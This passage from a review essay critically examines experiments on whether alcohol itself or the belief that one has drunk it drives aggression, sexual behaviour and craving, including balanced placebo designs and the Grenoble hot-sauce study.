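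Bushman and Cooper also suggested an explanation based on conditioning. The body tends to counteract a drug, and with experience it may begin to do so at the taste or smell, before the drug takes effect. A placebo that tastes of vodka would then set off this reaction with no alcohol to counteract. That could explain why, in the experiments with all three groups, people given a placebo were slightly less aggressive than people given plain tonic. But the theory also predicts that alcohol will have a particularly strong effect on people who can't taste it, because their bodies have not begun to counteract it. Bushman and Cooper acknowledged that the antiplacebo result does not fit this prediction.

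There is also a simpler statistical explanation, since only four experiments in the main analysis had an antiplacebo group. The confidence intervals for unnoticed alcohol and for belief alone both extend to 0.29, so either could account for the whole 0.25 difference between alcohol and control. The data don't establish that the drug and the belief have to work together, but they make it unlikely that either has a large effect on its own in men like these. This is a problem for the simplest versions of both the disinhibition and script accounts.

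### Experimenters who knew who was drunk

The effect of alcohol against control was −0.13 (interval −0.38 to 0.12) in experiments where the person dealing with the participants did not know what they had drunk or been told, and 0.46 in the rest. An experimenter who knows that a man has had four vodkas may speak to him differently, perhaps expecting trouble, and the man may respond to that.

This seems to me a more serious problem for the claim that alcohol causes aggression than Bushman and Cooper's conclusion suggests, because it removes the effect from the comparison they trusted most. Alcohol still increased aggression compared with a placebo, but by 0.28 instead of 0.76.

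The split between the two sets of experiments is also imprecise. Only 11 of the 30 reports mentioned whether the experimenter was blind, yet Bushman and Cooper classified every result as blind or not, so some of those counted as "not blind" must come from reports that didn't mention it. Careful experimenters may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

Other details of procedure mattered nearly as much. The effect of alcohol against control was −0.03 when experimenters distracted participants from how they felt, as Lang had recommended, and 0.61 when they did not. A supporter of the script account would expect this, since participants who monitor themselves for signs of drunkenness are more likely to act on them. They are also more likely to work out what the experimenter is looking for.

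The effect was 0.56 when participants had to give the other man some kind of unpleasant stimulus, and 0.04 when they had a harmless alternative. It was 0.82 when the strongest button delivered a shock described as "definitely unpleasant", but 0.08 when a middle button delivered that shock and the higher buttons delivered stronger ones. Drunk men therefore chose higher settings mainly when the settings were fairly mild and they had no way to avoid using them, conditions very different from those of a stabbing.

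Some of the results suggest that the drug itself has an effect. Alcohol had more effect on men who had gone without food for four hours than on men who had fasted for two, and stronger drinks produced larger differences from placebo. But four experiments that gave the same people several different doses showed no reliable trend.

### Provocation and restraint

The situation also made a large difference. Alcohol raised aggression by 0.69 over placebo when the opponent could hit back, and by 0.13 when he could not. Bushman and Cooper also listed experiments that changed one feature of the situation at a time. Jeavons and Taylor (1985) found a large effect of alcohol (d = 0.93) under ordinary conditions and none when they gave participants a norm of low aggression. Taylor and Sears (1988) had other people urge participants to give stronger shocks. Without urging, the alcohol and placebo groups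 behaved alike. The difference between them was 0.12 under mild pressure and 0.31 under strong pressure.

If alcohol simply released aggression, it would have done so even in the men whom nobody was urging. The impairment account explains this result better, because a reminder to go easy can be the most prominent cue.

Steele and Southwick (1985), in *Alcohol and social behavior I*, had already found a similar pattern across 34 studies and 12 kinds of social behaviour. They rated each test by whether participants had strong reasons both to do something and to hold back, as a man does when he has been insulted but knows he may be punished for retaliating. Intoxicated people behaved only a tenth of a standard deviation more extremely than sober ones when there was little conflict between these reasons, but a full standard deviation more extremely when there was a lot. That difference grew with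 the dose, and people's expectations about drinking did not account for it.

Steele and Southwick's explanation was that alcohol impairs the thinking people need to hold back, such as foreseeing the consequences or remembering their own standards. If nothing is holding them back, there is little for the alcohol to disrupt. This supports the disinhibition account's claim that alcohol weakens restraint. It gives much less support to the idea that drink reveals a person's true character, because in many of these experiments the impulse came from a provocation a few minutes earlier. The ratings also come from different experiments, which may have varied in more than the amount of conflict.

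### Heavy drinkers, and aggression towards women

The 1975 experiment by Lang and his colleagues did most to persuade people of the power of belief, but it is not among the 30 in the main analysis because its participants were heavy drinkers. Bushman and Cooper analysed male heavy drinkers separately, in six balanced placebo experiments that included Lang's. The effect was −0.24 for alcohol against control and −0.33 for placebo against control. All four comparisons were in the direction of *less* aggression, but none differed reliably from zero.

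Lang's result therefore did not hold up even among the kind of men he had chosen. Three of the other experiments measured verbal aggression, so this does not prove that his finding about shocks was due to chance, but the finding is no longer reliable enough to support other claims. Bushman and Cooper suggested that heavy drinkers may have become tolerant to alcohol. That could explain why alcohol had so little effect on them, but not why believing they had drunk it had no effect.

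The results looked different in the few experiments that had women as targets. People who had unknowingly drunk alcohol were 0.51 standard deviations more aggressive than the control group towards a woman, and 0.30 less aggressive towards a man. Bushman and Cooper thought that alcohol might either weaken the usual inhibition against attacking a woman or provide an excuse for doing so. People who think they have drunk only tonic have no such excuse, so this comparison favours weakened inhibition. The evidence is thin, with only seven effect sizes. In some experiments the target was always of the same sex as the participant, so it is hard to tell whether the target's sex or the participant's made the difference.

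*The Proximal Effects of Acute Alcohol Consumption on Male-to-Female Aggression* (Crane and colleagues, 2016) pooled 22 experiments published between 1981 and 2014 and found that alcohol increased men's aggression towards women, with an overall effect size of 0.36. This means the average man who had drunk alcohol was more aggressive than about 64 percent of those who had not. The effects were similar for sexual aggression (0.32) and aggression towards a partner (0.45). The analysis compared men who received alcohol with men who received none, so it shows that drinking matters but not how much of the effect comes from belief.

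Exum (2006), in *Alcohol and Aggression*, reviewed seven meta-analyses and concluded that belief has a minimal effect on aggression. She also rejected the idea that alcohol inevitably releases an innate tendency to violence. In her view, alcohol weakens people's usual control over their behaviour, and provocation, frustration or a quarrel then triggers aggression. This view combines parts of the disinhibition and impairment accounts, and it fits the experiments on threats and social pressure better than a drug effect or a belief effect alone.

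*Alcohol expectancies and intoxicated aggression* (2006), a review from the same year, gives belief a slightly larger role. It accepts that expecting alcohol to cause aggression can help to cause it, but only when the drug has already turned the drinker's attention to something that encourages aggression. The review also casts doubt on the idea that people become aggressive because drink gives them an excuse, since studies have produced mixed results on whether others blame a drunk person less. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because drinkers can expect to be forgiven even if they are wrong.

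### Belief matters more for sex

In *Alcohol and Sexual Assault*, Abbey, Zawacki and colleagues (2001) note that researchers' conclusions about belief and alcohol differ depending on whether they study aggression or sexual behaviour. They describe alcohol's effects on aggression as mainly pharmacological. Belief has the larger role in men's sexual arousal. Norris (1994) reports in *Alcohol and Female Sexuality* that experiments on men have generally found the same belief effect as Wilson and Lawson did.

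Believing that they have drunk alcohol can also make people want another drink. Christiansen and colleagues tested 64 students twice, once with a drink they thought contained vodka (the placebo) and once with a drink they knew did not (the control). Neither contained a meaningful amount of alcohol. Afterwards the students tasted an orange drink and what they believed was beer. The supposed beer made up 50 percent of what they drank after the placebo, compared with 44 percent after the control. Their craving rose only after the placebo. Whether the laboratory was plain or fitted out as a pub made no difference. The placebo was lemonade with vodka around the rim and the control was water, so taste and smell may have contributed to the effect.

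Belief may affect sexual arousal and a taste for beer because anticipation alone can produce both feelings, whereas people usually need a reason, such as an insult, to give someone a painful shock. This is only a conjecture, but it would explain the results without supposing that people have learned a script for sex and none for fighting.

Norris reports that about half of both men and women believe that alcohol enhances or disinhibits sexual behaviour, but the balanced placebo experiments found no effect of belief on women's arousal. At the symposium summarised in *Understanding alcohol expectancy effects*, Norris and her colleagues presented a later review of placebo experiments with women. It found effects of belief in only a few areas, so sharing the cultural expectation is evidently not enough to make someone act on it.

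Norris discusses the explanation that women are more conflicted about sex, because of social disapproval and the risk of pregnancy, and that merely believing they have drunk alcohol is not enough to overcome this. She calls it appealing but largely untested. It is also hard to reconcile with Lang's finding that this belief had the most effect on men who felt guilty about sex. If inhibition makes alcohol a more useful excuse for men, it is not obvious why inhibition should make the excuse useless to women.

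As women's blood alcohol rises, blood flow to the vagina falls and orgasm takes longer and becomes less intense, yet they report feeling more aroused. Men's reports follow their physical responses. A woman who feels warm and light-headed after a few drinks may interpret those feelings as arousal because she has learned that alcohol has that effect. That would be a kind of script, but one that requires real alcohol. The experiments involved small numbers of mostly young women with fairly liberal attitudes to sex.

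## Whether participants believed what they were told

The balanced placebo design works only if participants believe what the experimenter tells them. Most adults know how alcohol tastes and feels, so they may notice whether they have been given it. *A message in a bottle* (Bègue, Subra and colleagues, 2008) reports that suspicion has reached 60 or even 90 percent in some experiments, and that the antiplacebo group is especially prone to it.

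### Noticing the alcohol, or its absence

*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of placebo manipulations in alcohol-challenge studies* (Schlauch, Waesche and colleagues, 2010) pooled 44 studies that had asked participants how many drinks they thought they had had and how drunk they felt. The alcohol and placebo groups generally gave very different answers to both questions. The gap depended partly on the drinkers' breath alcohol level and on whether the experiment was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the staff they dealt with knew who had drunk what.

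The share of people who believe a placebo contains alcohol varies widely between studies. In *Using Placebo Beverages in Group Alcohol Studies* (2018), 240 people drank placebos in groups of three, and more than 99 percent later said they had drunk some alcohol. In *Effects of acute alcohol consumption on emotion recognition in social alcohol drinkers*, only 45 percent of the placebo group thought their drink contained alcohol, compared with 90 percent of the alcohol group. *Alcohol and morality* describes an experiment in which 66 percent of the placebo group worked out that they had received a placebo.

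Part of the variation probably comes from how the question was asked. *Alcohol and morality* explained the aim of the study to participants before asking which group they thought they had been in. The possible answers included having been promised alcohol and not given it. Some people who had suspected nothing at the time may have picked that answer with hindsight. Asking participants to estimate how much alcohol was in the drink can instead understate suspicion, because someone with doubts can give a low number.

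Failed deception does more than add noise. It can make an effect of belief look like an effect of the drug. Suppose that believing one has drunk alcohol raises aggression by 0.4 standard deviations, and that alcohol itself does nothing. Suppose also that these are the shares of each group who think they have drunk alcohol:

| | Given alcohol | Given tonic only |
|---|---|---|
| Told alcohol | 90% | 45% |
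| Told tonic only | 60% | 0% |

The top row borrows the figures from the emotion recognition experiment, and the 60 percent is the lower of the two suspicion rates that Bègue and colleagues mention. The usual subtraction for belief compares the top row with the bottom row:

$$\text{Belief} = 0.4 \times \left(\frac{0.90 + 0.45}{2} - \frac{0.60 + 0}{2}\right) = 0.15$$

The subtraction for the drug compares the left column with the right:

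$$\text{Drug} = 0.4 \times \left(\frac{0.90 + 0.60}{2} - \frac{0.45 + 0}{2}\right) = 0.21$$

The experimenter would report that alcohol matters more than belief, even though alcohol has no effect in this example. Bushman and Cooper's pooled results for aggression look a little like this, at about 0.17 for the drug and −0.03 for belief. But failed deception can't fully explain those results, because it shrinks a belief effect and would reduce it to zero only if the instructions had not changed what people believed.

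Lyvers and Maltzman's instructions failed to convince the 20 people in their antiplacebo group, and they concluded that the design cannot separate the effects of the drug from those of belief at any dose large enough to affect behaviour. That may be too pessimistic, because experimenters can give people another explanation for how they feel. In *Improving credibility of instructions in the balanced placebo design*, 42 people drank enough to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.055 percent after hearing that their drinks contained no alcohol. The experimenters falsely told some of them that they had also been given a second drug that would make them feel drunk. Those people felt less intoxicated by alcohol than a comparison group given no such explanation, although they reported just as much physical impairment. They also doubted the experimenters less often and took longer to start doubting them.

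This clever solution creates a problem for anyone studying misbehaviour. A man who thinks a drug is making him woozy has an excuse for behaving badly, much as he would if he thought he was drunk. If he then insults someone, it's hard to say whether the alcohol or the excuse caused it.

### Saying what the experimenter expects

Experimenters usually check whether a deception worked by asking the participants, who may not answer frankly. A participant who has just been told that his drink was plain tonic might feel awkward saying it was obviously vodka. Psychologists call this kind of pressure experimenter demand. Knight, Barbaree and Boland ran an experiment on its role in the balanced placebo design in 1986. Bègue and colleagues cite them for the worry that participants are afraid to contradict the experimenter.

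If this happens often, a reassuring check is very weak evidence that participants believed what they were told. They could agree that they had drunk tonic and later tell their friends they had been given vodka. Published suspicion rates would then be too low, and experiments where the deception seemed to work would have the same weaknesses as those where it visibly failed.

Collins and Searles (1988), in *Alcohol and the Balanced-Placebo Design*, objected that Knight and his colleagues had not adequately tested whether demand was responsible. They also thought that the interpretation of the results raised issues that the experiment could not address. Knight and his colleagues replied the same year. But even if Collins and Searles were right, a poor test of the demand hypothesis would leave it open. The burden is arguably on the experimenters who rely on these checks, because they need the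 answers to be honest.

Demand could also distort the behaviour that the experiment is meant to measure. A student who realises he is in a study of drink and aggression might choose a stronger shock because he thinks the researchers want him to. He would be using his idea of how drunk people behave, as in the script account, but he would have no reason to do the same in a bar. Lang's reaction-time test was an attempt to rule this out. A more direct solution is to hide the experiment's connection with alcohol, and to have someone who seems not to know what was in the drink ask the questions about it.

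### Placebo drinkers who try harder

Even a placebo group that believes what it was told is not a neutral baseline, because people who think they are drunk may expect to think less clearly and take more care as a result. *Understanding alcohol expectancy effects* summarises a symposium that Maria Testa organised in 2005, where Testa and Antonia Abbey presented papers suggesting that placebo drinkers compensate in this way. These drinkers may watch more closely for cues about what is going on around them, in both real and imagined social situations. Similarly, placebo participants in John Curtin's research seemed to monitor their own performance more closely, and they performed better.

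*Is Behavioral Tolerance Learned?*, a review of how drinkers come to tolerate alcohol, describes experiments in which people practised a task over several drinking sessions and then unknowingly received a placebo. All of them showed some sign of compensating, by doing the task faster and better. Bodily conditioning could produce this without deliberate effort, but another experiment makes effort look more likely. As Bodnár, Nagy and colleagues (2020) recount in *Alcohol and Placebo*, Fillmore and colleagues gave people fake alcohol or fake caffeine before they had to track a moving target, and told them the drug would either help or hinder them. With the supposed caffeine, people did better if they expected help and worse if they expected hindrance. With the supposed alcohol, those who expected hindrance did better than those who expected help. Bodnár and colleagues suggest that these people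 felt at a disadvantage and tried harder to make up for it.

It is easy to see how this could affect the comparisons between groups. Let B be the amount by which belief raises aggression, D the amount by which the drug raises it, K the amount by which placebo drinkers hold themselves back because they think they are drunk, and K′ the same thing for people who really are drunk. Then

$$\text{Placebo} - \text{Control} = B - K$$

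$$\text{Alcohol} - \text{Placebo} = D + (K - K')$$

Comparing the placebo group with the control group understates the effect of belief. Comparing the alcohol group with the placebo group overstates the effect of the drug if drunk people are worse at holding themselves back than sober people who only think they are drunk, which seems likely. With B = 0.2, K = 0.3, D = 0.1 and K′ = 0.1, the placebo group would be 0.1 less aggressive than the control group, and the alcohol group 0.3 more aggressive than the placebo group. In the pooled experiments that ran all three groups, the differences were −0.10 and 0.26.

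I chose those numbers to fit, and many others would fit just as well, including a B of zero. This is the problem with using compensation to defend the script account, since it can explain either result. If placebo drinkers are more aggressive than the control group, belief causes aggression, and if they are not, they must have been compensating. The defence is only convincing where there is separate evidence of compensation, such as the better performance that Curtin found. That evidence comes mostly from tests of skill, where people have an obvious reason to want to do well. It is less clear that participants giving electric shocks want to be especially considerate.

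Compensation also complicates the idea of a script. A placebo drinker who becomes more careful is acting on a belief about alcohol, but doing the opposite of what drunk people are supposed to do. Beliefs about alcohol are evidently not enough to predict people's behaviour, since it also matters whether they want to give in to the expected effect or resist it.

### The food-tasting company in Grenoble

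Bègue and colleagues thought that earlier experiments had underestimated the effect of belief because participants were suspicious, so they disguised their own experiment as a taste test. They invented a company called Stat-Food, with its own logo, posters and uniformed hostesses, and advertised in the regional newspaper for men to taste "energy food" at 14 euros an hour. During a long telephone interview, they hid a question about alcohol in a list of 30 foods that the men might be unwilling to eat. The men who turned up had a range of jobs and levels of education, and had no reason to think that the study was about alcohol.

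The experiment had nine groups instead of four. The men drank cocktails with no alcohol, a moderate dose (aimed at a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent) or a high dose (0.1 percent). At each dose, the experimenters told a third of the men that the cocktails contained no alcohol, a third that they contained two or three glasses' worth of vodka, and a third that they contained five or six. Three of the nine groups were therefore told the truth.

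The best trick was used on the antiplacebo groups. Earlier experimenters had tried to hide the taste of alcohol, but these men were told that the drink was a new product for people who like the taste but don't want the alcohol, so tasting it gave them no reason for doubt. For the placebo groups, staff sprayed alcohol on the glasses. Loud music and small tasks distracted everyone from how they felt.

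The provocation began before the drinks, when an accomplice posing as another taster acted annoyed at having to give up his turn, glared at the participant and swore. The participant then had ten minutes to drink three cocktails and another twenty for the alcohol to take effect. The accomplice came back, seasoned a dish of mashed potato for the participant, kicked his chair on the way out and shouted that the mash would blow his head off. The participant had to eat it or lose 15 euros.

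Next it was the participant's turn to season the accomplice's mash. A second accomplice, who had been friendly to him in the waiting room, said he would take revenge if he were the participant. The participant then had five minutes alone, behind a screen, with 50 small doses of Tabasco and 80 of salt. A chart included a warning that six doses of Tabasco might make a person vomit. The experimenters measured aggression by how much Tabasco and salt he used.

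On average the men added about six doses of Tabasco and between four and five of salt, but one man added 47 doses of Tabasco and one added 78 of salt. Later, a man posing as the company's manager asked them what they had done, and they admitted to roughly two-thirds of it. Bègue and colleagues reasonably took this to mean that the men knew they had behaved badly.

The more alcohol the men thought they had drunk, the more they put in the mash (slope B = 0.13 on a logarithmic scale, p just under 0.05). The amount they had actually drunk made no detectable difference (B = 0.01, p about 0.94). Lang and his colleagues had found the same pattern with electric shocks in 1975.

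The result for belief was only just statistically significant, with a t value of 1.99 against a threshold of about 1.98 for 117 men. The 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from barely above zero to about 0.26. Belief accounted for about 3.5 percent of the variation in aggression that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Removing two extreme values made the result slightly stronger, so it doesn't depend on the man with 47 doses of Tabasco.

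The result could depend on who was excluded. The experimenters dropped six men who doubted what they had been told about their drinks and eleven who suspected the accomplice. Excluding doubters makes sense when testing the effect of belief, but it weakens the protection that random assignment provides, because people who see through a trick may differ from people who don't. The result is so close to the threshold that a few men could move it to either side, and no analysis includes the excluded men. The accepted manuscript's head count is also inconsistent. It reports telephone interviews with 358 men, but the men it lists as screened out, absent or used in pilot sessions already add up to 358, which would leave nobody to take part. This is probably a reporting error, but it makes it hard to tell how selective the final sample was.

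Six doubters is a very small number compared with suspicion rates of 60 percent, and the experimenters probably deserve credit for that. The person who asked about the drinks pretended not to know what had been in them, in line with Knight's argument. But he asked two to six hours later, and a man who had felt a passing doubt might not have bothered to mention it.

The measure of aggression was also unreliable. Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the parts of a measure agree more closely, was 0.53 for Tabasco and salt together, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. With only two parts, an alpha of 0.53 implies a correlation of about 0.36, so the men who used a lot of Tabasco were often not the ones who used a lot of salt. A man who likes spicy food might also add several doses of Tabasco without meaning any harm. The participants had first seasoned a portion for themselves, but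 the analysis did not adjust for how spicy they made it.

An unreliable measure usually hides real effects, so it is a better reason to doubt that alcohol had no effect than to dismiss the effect of belief. Converted to correlations, the effects are about 0.19 for belief and 0.01 for alcohol, each with a margin of error of about 0.19. The true effect of alcohol could therefore be as large as the effect the experimenters found for belief. Although they found an effect only for belief, they did not show that belief matters more than alcohol.

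Bègue and colleagues had expected both to matter, and they offered three explanations for finding no effect of alcohol. Some of the men may already have been sobering up, hot sauce may be a less sensitive measure of aggression than shocks, and the provocation may have been so strong that sober men retaliated as much as drunk ones. The first is doubtful because they measured aggression about 37 minutes after the drinks, and they put the usual peak of intoxication at 45 to 60 minutes. The third is plausible but doesn't fit well with Taylor and Sears, who found that the difference between alcohol and placebo grew when other people urged participants on.

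Pay may also have affected the results. Men in the high-dose groups had agreed to stay for seven hours so they could sober up, and expected 98 euros. Men given no alcohol had agreed to stay for two hours and expected 28. The larger payment may have made men more forgiving, and so less aggressive. The experimenters found no relationship between time spent and aggression, but because the time depended on the dose, they could not have separated the effects of the two.

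The experiment gives some support to the claim that men who believe they have drunk alcohol can become more aggressive when someone has insulted them, kicked them and encouraged them to retaliate. Every man was provoked, so it doesn't show what the belief does without provocation. The pooled average effect is close to zero, and one fairly small experiment with a p value just under 0.05 is not enough to overturn that, even though its deception was better than most.

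### Drinking in company

Outside the laboratory, most people drink with others, and a script for drunken behaviour should be easier to follow in company. Bodnár and colleagues tested this on students in Budapest. Each student drank four cocktails, 15 minutes apart, of Coke with either rum or an alcohol-free rum flavouring. Before the first drink and after each one, they rated themselves on 17 scales, including one from shy to relieved and another from fully sober to completely drunk.

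| Setting | Told | Given | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Rum | Rum | 21 |
| Individual | Rum | Flavouring | 16 |
| Social | Rum | Rum | 45 |
| Social | Rum | Flavouring | 39 |
| Social | Flavouring | Rum | 15 |

Three of the 45 people in the third row knew that they were drinking rum. The experimenters put them among the 15 people in the last row to make the cover story more convincing. Nobody was both told they were getting flavouring and given it, so there was no control group. The "individual" sessions had three to six people each.

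Bodnár and colleagues claim in their abstract and discussion that company strengthened the effects of drinking and that there was a significant compensation effect, but their results section reports neither. They found no significant difference between people who drank alone and people who drank in company, or between people who knew they were drinking rum and people who thought it was flavouring. They count one prediction as confirmed, which is that people who thought they were drinking rum would feel the same whether or not they were. They found no significant difference there either, but with groups of 21 and 16, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

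Of the 15 people who drank rum and thought it was flavouring, 12 said at the end that they felt more inebriated than when they arrived. It seems likely that they were drunk. Four measures of rum contain about 60 millilitres of pure alcohol, as much as the strong cocktails in Grenoble, and when the researchers tested the drinks beforehand, they estimated a final blood alcohol level of 0.11 percent. Yet they also argue that the drinks were too weak to make anyone feel drunk, so the feelings must have come from expectation.

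*Using Placebo Beverages in Group Alcohol Studies* provides better evidence about the effect of drinking in company. Its 240 placebo drinkers, in groups of three, felt more intoxicated after their drinks, and the increase was about the same as in earlier studies where people drank placebos alone. How intoxicated each person felt did not depend on how the other two in the group felt. This is mildly surprising for the script account, but the study measured how people felt and not how they treated each other, and people might act drunker in company without feeling drunker.

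### A newer attempt at all four groups

Some experimenters leave out the antiplacebo group. *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition* describes an experiment with only alcohol, placebo and control groups, because a convincing antiplacebo is so difficult to arrange. This avoids a deception that might fail, but it also removes the only group that shows what alcohol does to people who don't know they have had any. These practical choices matter enough in aggression research that Brockdorf, Baildon and colleagues (2025) devoted a methodological review, *Alcohol administration in studies of human aggression*, to how experimenters give people alcohol.

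McNeill, Monk and colleagues (2021), in *Intoxication without anticipation*, kept all four groups and used a new way of disguising grain alcohol for the antiplacebo. They tested 100 people before and after a drink. Drinking alcohol impaired inhibitory control more than believing one had drunk it. Belief, but not alcohol, increased people's attention to things connected with drinking. Both increased craving, but alcohol increased it more.

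When the participants could then drink as much as they liked, those who had been given alcohol drank more, but those who only believed they had been given it did not. In Marlatt's taste test, belief increased drinking and alcohol did not. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results conflict, but together they make it hard to claim that either belief or the drug generally controls how much people drink. *The Influence of Placebo Effect on Craving and Cognitive Performance*, a systematic review, found that belief raises craving, but it was unclear whether people drink as much after a placebo as after alcohol.

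McNeill and colleagues also asked why alcohol led to more drinking. An increase in craving explained part of the effect. Loss of inhibitory control, which would be roughly the explanation under the disinhibition account, did not explain it. The alcohol seems to have made people want another drink more, rather than releasing a wish they had been holding back.

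## Studies of beliefs about alcohol in which nobody drinks

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble with disguised drinks by leaving out the alcohol. The drug then can't explain a difference between two groups, and nobody has to be convinced that an alcoholic drink is alcohol-free. Some of these experiments still use a fake drink, while others only show people a picture of a bottle or flash the word "beer" on a screen. Both kinds can test whether beliefs about alcohol change behaviour without it, but they can't measure what alcohol itself contributes to drunken behaviour.

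### Where the beliefs come from

For the script account to hold, people must learn some of their beliefs about drunkenness from something other than being drunk. Otherwise, those beliefs might just be an accurate record of what the drug does to them. Children hold such beliefs before they first drink, and Bartholow and Heinz (2006), in *Alcohol and Aggression Without Consumption*, cite research showing that children and young adults learn a good deal about alcohol from the mass media. They also mention a bar study by Wall and colleagues, in which people expected alcohol to make them more aggressive and more inclined to take risks, but these expectations did not match their experience of being drunk. Bartholow and Heinz take this as a sign that beliefs about alcohol and aggression come mostly from indirect sources.

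This is good evidence that the beliefs come before the drinking, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A child who has watched an uncle drink and get loud at Christmas has learned from observation, and alcohol may be what makes the uncle loud.

Ron Roizen had pointed out that the early experimenters seldom measured what people think alcohol does. In *Loosening Up*, Roizen (1983) analysed survey answers from 605 American men who were drinkers when interviewed in 1973. The men had said how often alcohol had each of 12 effects on them. The survey team mainly wanted to know whether reactions such as dizziness protect some people from heavy drinking, and Roizen recalled that the questions about mood were "just thrown in for cover".

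| "Alcohol makes me..." | At least sometimes | At least usually |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 79% | 43% |
| Romantic | 70% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 38% | 8% |
| Argumentative | 34% | 2% |
| Sad | 18% | 2% |
| Mean | 15% | 2% |

Hardly any of the men thought that alcohol always affected them in the same way. Even for friendliness, only 10 percent chose "always". The answers also mix belief with memory. Among men who sometimes had five or more drinks at a sitting, 51 percent said that alcohol at least sometimes made them aggressive, compared with 21 percent of men who never drank that much, perhaps because the heavier drinkers had drunk enough to see this effect in themselves.

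Forty-seven percent of these men reported both a pleasant effect (friendly, talkative or romantic) and a nasty one (mean, aggressive or argumentative). Fewer than one in 200 reported a nasty effect without a pleasant one. The men therefore did not divide into happy drunks and mean drunks, as people often say drinkers do. If drinkers follow a script, most of them seem to know several parts, and something about the occasion must determine which one they play.

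Roizen also noticed that people may believe one thing about alcohol in general and another about its effect on themselves. In a separate survey of adults in one county, 62 percent tended to agree that drink can often bring out the worst in people, but only about one in eight had been ashamed of something they had done while drinking in the past year. Both answers could be accurate if a minority of drinkers cause most of the trouble. Still, a man who thinks alcohol makes other people violent has not necessarily learned to be violent when he drinks.

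### Three ways a belief could change conduct

One possibility is automatic activation. Many psychologists picture memory as a network linking ideas that often occur together, such as bread and butter, so thinking of one makes it easier to think of the other. If someone has linked alcohol with fighting, seeing a beer bottle may bring aggressive thoughts to mind more readily, even if he has drunk nothing and doesn't notice the connection.

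Friedman, McCarthy and colleagues (2007), in *Interactive Effects of Alcohol Outcome Expectancies and Alcohol Cues on Nonconsumptive Behavior*, suggest two ways the activated idea could affect behaviour. It might change how a person sees a situation, so that a clumsy remark sounds like an insult, or it might activate a motive, such as the wish to retaliate. The effects should differ in timing, because an activated idea should fade quickly, whereas a motive may last until the person has acted on it.

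A belief could also work by offering an excuse, the explanation Lang favoured. Like the disinhibition account, this assumes that the wish to misbehave was there all along, but here the belief removes the restraint, so the alcohol doesn't have to.

Finally, people may mistake ordinary feelings for drunkenness. A man who thinks there is vodka in his glass might notice that his face is warm, decide that the drink is working, and start to behave as he thinks drunk people do. Robin Room made a similar point about real alcohol at the 1983 volume's conference, where he said that drinking makes people feel different and "then we stuff meaning into" the feeling. The weaker effect of alcohol on distracted participants fits this explanation, but an experiment by Heermans (1980), listed by Bushman and Cooper, counts against it. Participants were given a tranquilliser or an energising drug as another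 possible explanation for their arousal, and this did not significantly change the effect of alcohol.

A fake drink could affect behaviour in any of these ways, but a word such as "beer" on a screen could do so only by automatic activation, because reading it doesn't make people think they are drunk.

### Fake drinks

In the experiment for J. T. Alioto's 1974 dissertation, everyone received an inert substance. Some participants expected alcohol, others expected marijuana, and comparison groups for each drug expected a placebo. According to Bushman and Cooper, the people who expected alcohol were the most aggressive and those who expected marijuana were the least aggressive.

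The marijuana group makes this study more informative than another comparison of fake vodka with tonic. If people became aggressive because any intoxicating drug gave them an excuse, those who expected marijuana should have become more aggressive too. Alioto's participants seem instead to have acted on what they believed about the particular drug. Marijuana may be a poor excuse for violence because people think of it as calming, but that explanation also depends on what people believe about the drug.

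The result is hard to trust because it is so large. Believing that one had received alcohol raised aggression by 1.03 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.56 to 1.50), so the average person who believed this was more aggressive than about 85 percent of the comparison group. The pooled experiments that ran all three groups found no comparable effect. Alioto's procedure may have made the belief unusually powerful, or the participants may have guessed the experiment's purpose.

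Assefi and Garry (2003), in *ABSOLUT® Memory Distortions*, used a fake drink to study eyewitness memory. Earlier experiments had found that believing they had drunk alcohol affected people's social behaviour but not their memory for lists of words. Assefi and Garry thought an eyewitness test might give a different result because it has a social side, as witnesses often hear someone else's version of events and have to decide whether to go along with it.

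The experimenters seated students in a room set up as a bar and gave them all plain tonic. Half the students thought it was vodka and tonic, because the experimenters poured it from Absolut bottles and rubbed the glasses with limes soaked in vodka. The students watched slides of a man shoplifting in a bookshop and then spent 12 minutes on puzzles. Next they read an account of the theft that contained false details about four of eight objects, such as the wrong colour for a candle. In the final test, they chose between the detail they had seen and an alternative, and rated their confidence.

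Among the 117 students whose results could be used, those who thought they had been drinking were more likely to accept the false details (p = 0.04, d of about 0.38). The two groups did equally well on objects that the account had not misdescribed, so they had apparently paid equal attention to the slides. Assefi and Garry concluded that the fake vodka had not affected memory itself but had made people more willing to accept the experimenter's suggestions. It also made them more confident in their answers, whether right or wrong, by about 0.63 standard deviations.

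These students weren't acting out the usual idea of a drunk witness. Many people believe that drinking damages memory, so a student playing that part should have remembered less and felt less sure. The results fit better with the idea that drink makes people agreeable and pleased with themselves. But that explanation depends on choosing the script after seeing the behaviour, which was also the weakness of the explanation for women's anxiety in the early experiments.

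The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. In each group, one volunteer drew an envelope that determined what everyone in the room was told about the drinks. A noisy session or a persuasive experimenter would have affected the whole group, but the analysis treats the 117 students as if each had been tested separately. Accounting for the grouping could easily raise the p value from 0.04 to above the usual 0.05 threshold.

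### Words and pictures

Bartholow and Heinz showed 121 students a picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a string of letters, and the students pressed a key to say whether the letters made an English word. Psychologists call this priming. If a picture has brought aggressive ideas to mind, people should recognise aggressive words a little faster.

| Picture | Aggressive words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|
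| Alcohol | 551 ms | 562 ms |
| Weapon | 549 ms | 562 ms |
| Plant | 559 ms | 552 ms |

After pictures of alcohol or weapons, the students recognised aggressive words faster than neutral ones, and after pictures of plants they recognised them slightly slower. The overall pattern is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0004). However, compared with plant pictures, alcohol pictures sped up recognition of aggressive words by 8 milliseconds and slowed recognition of neutral words by 10, so the aggressive words account for less than half of the difference between alcohol and plants. A link between alcohol and aggression in memory would not obviously slow the neutral words. The alcohol pictures weren't simply more distracting, either, because the type of picture made no difference to how quickly students rejected strings that weren't words.

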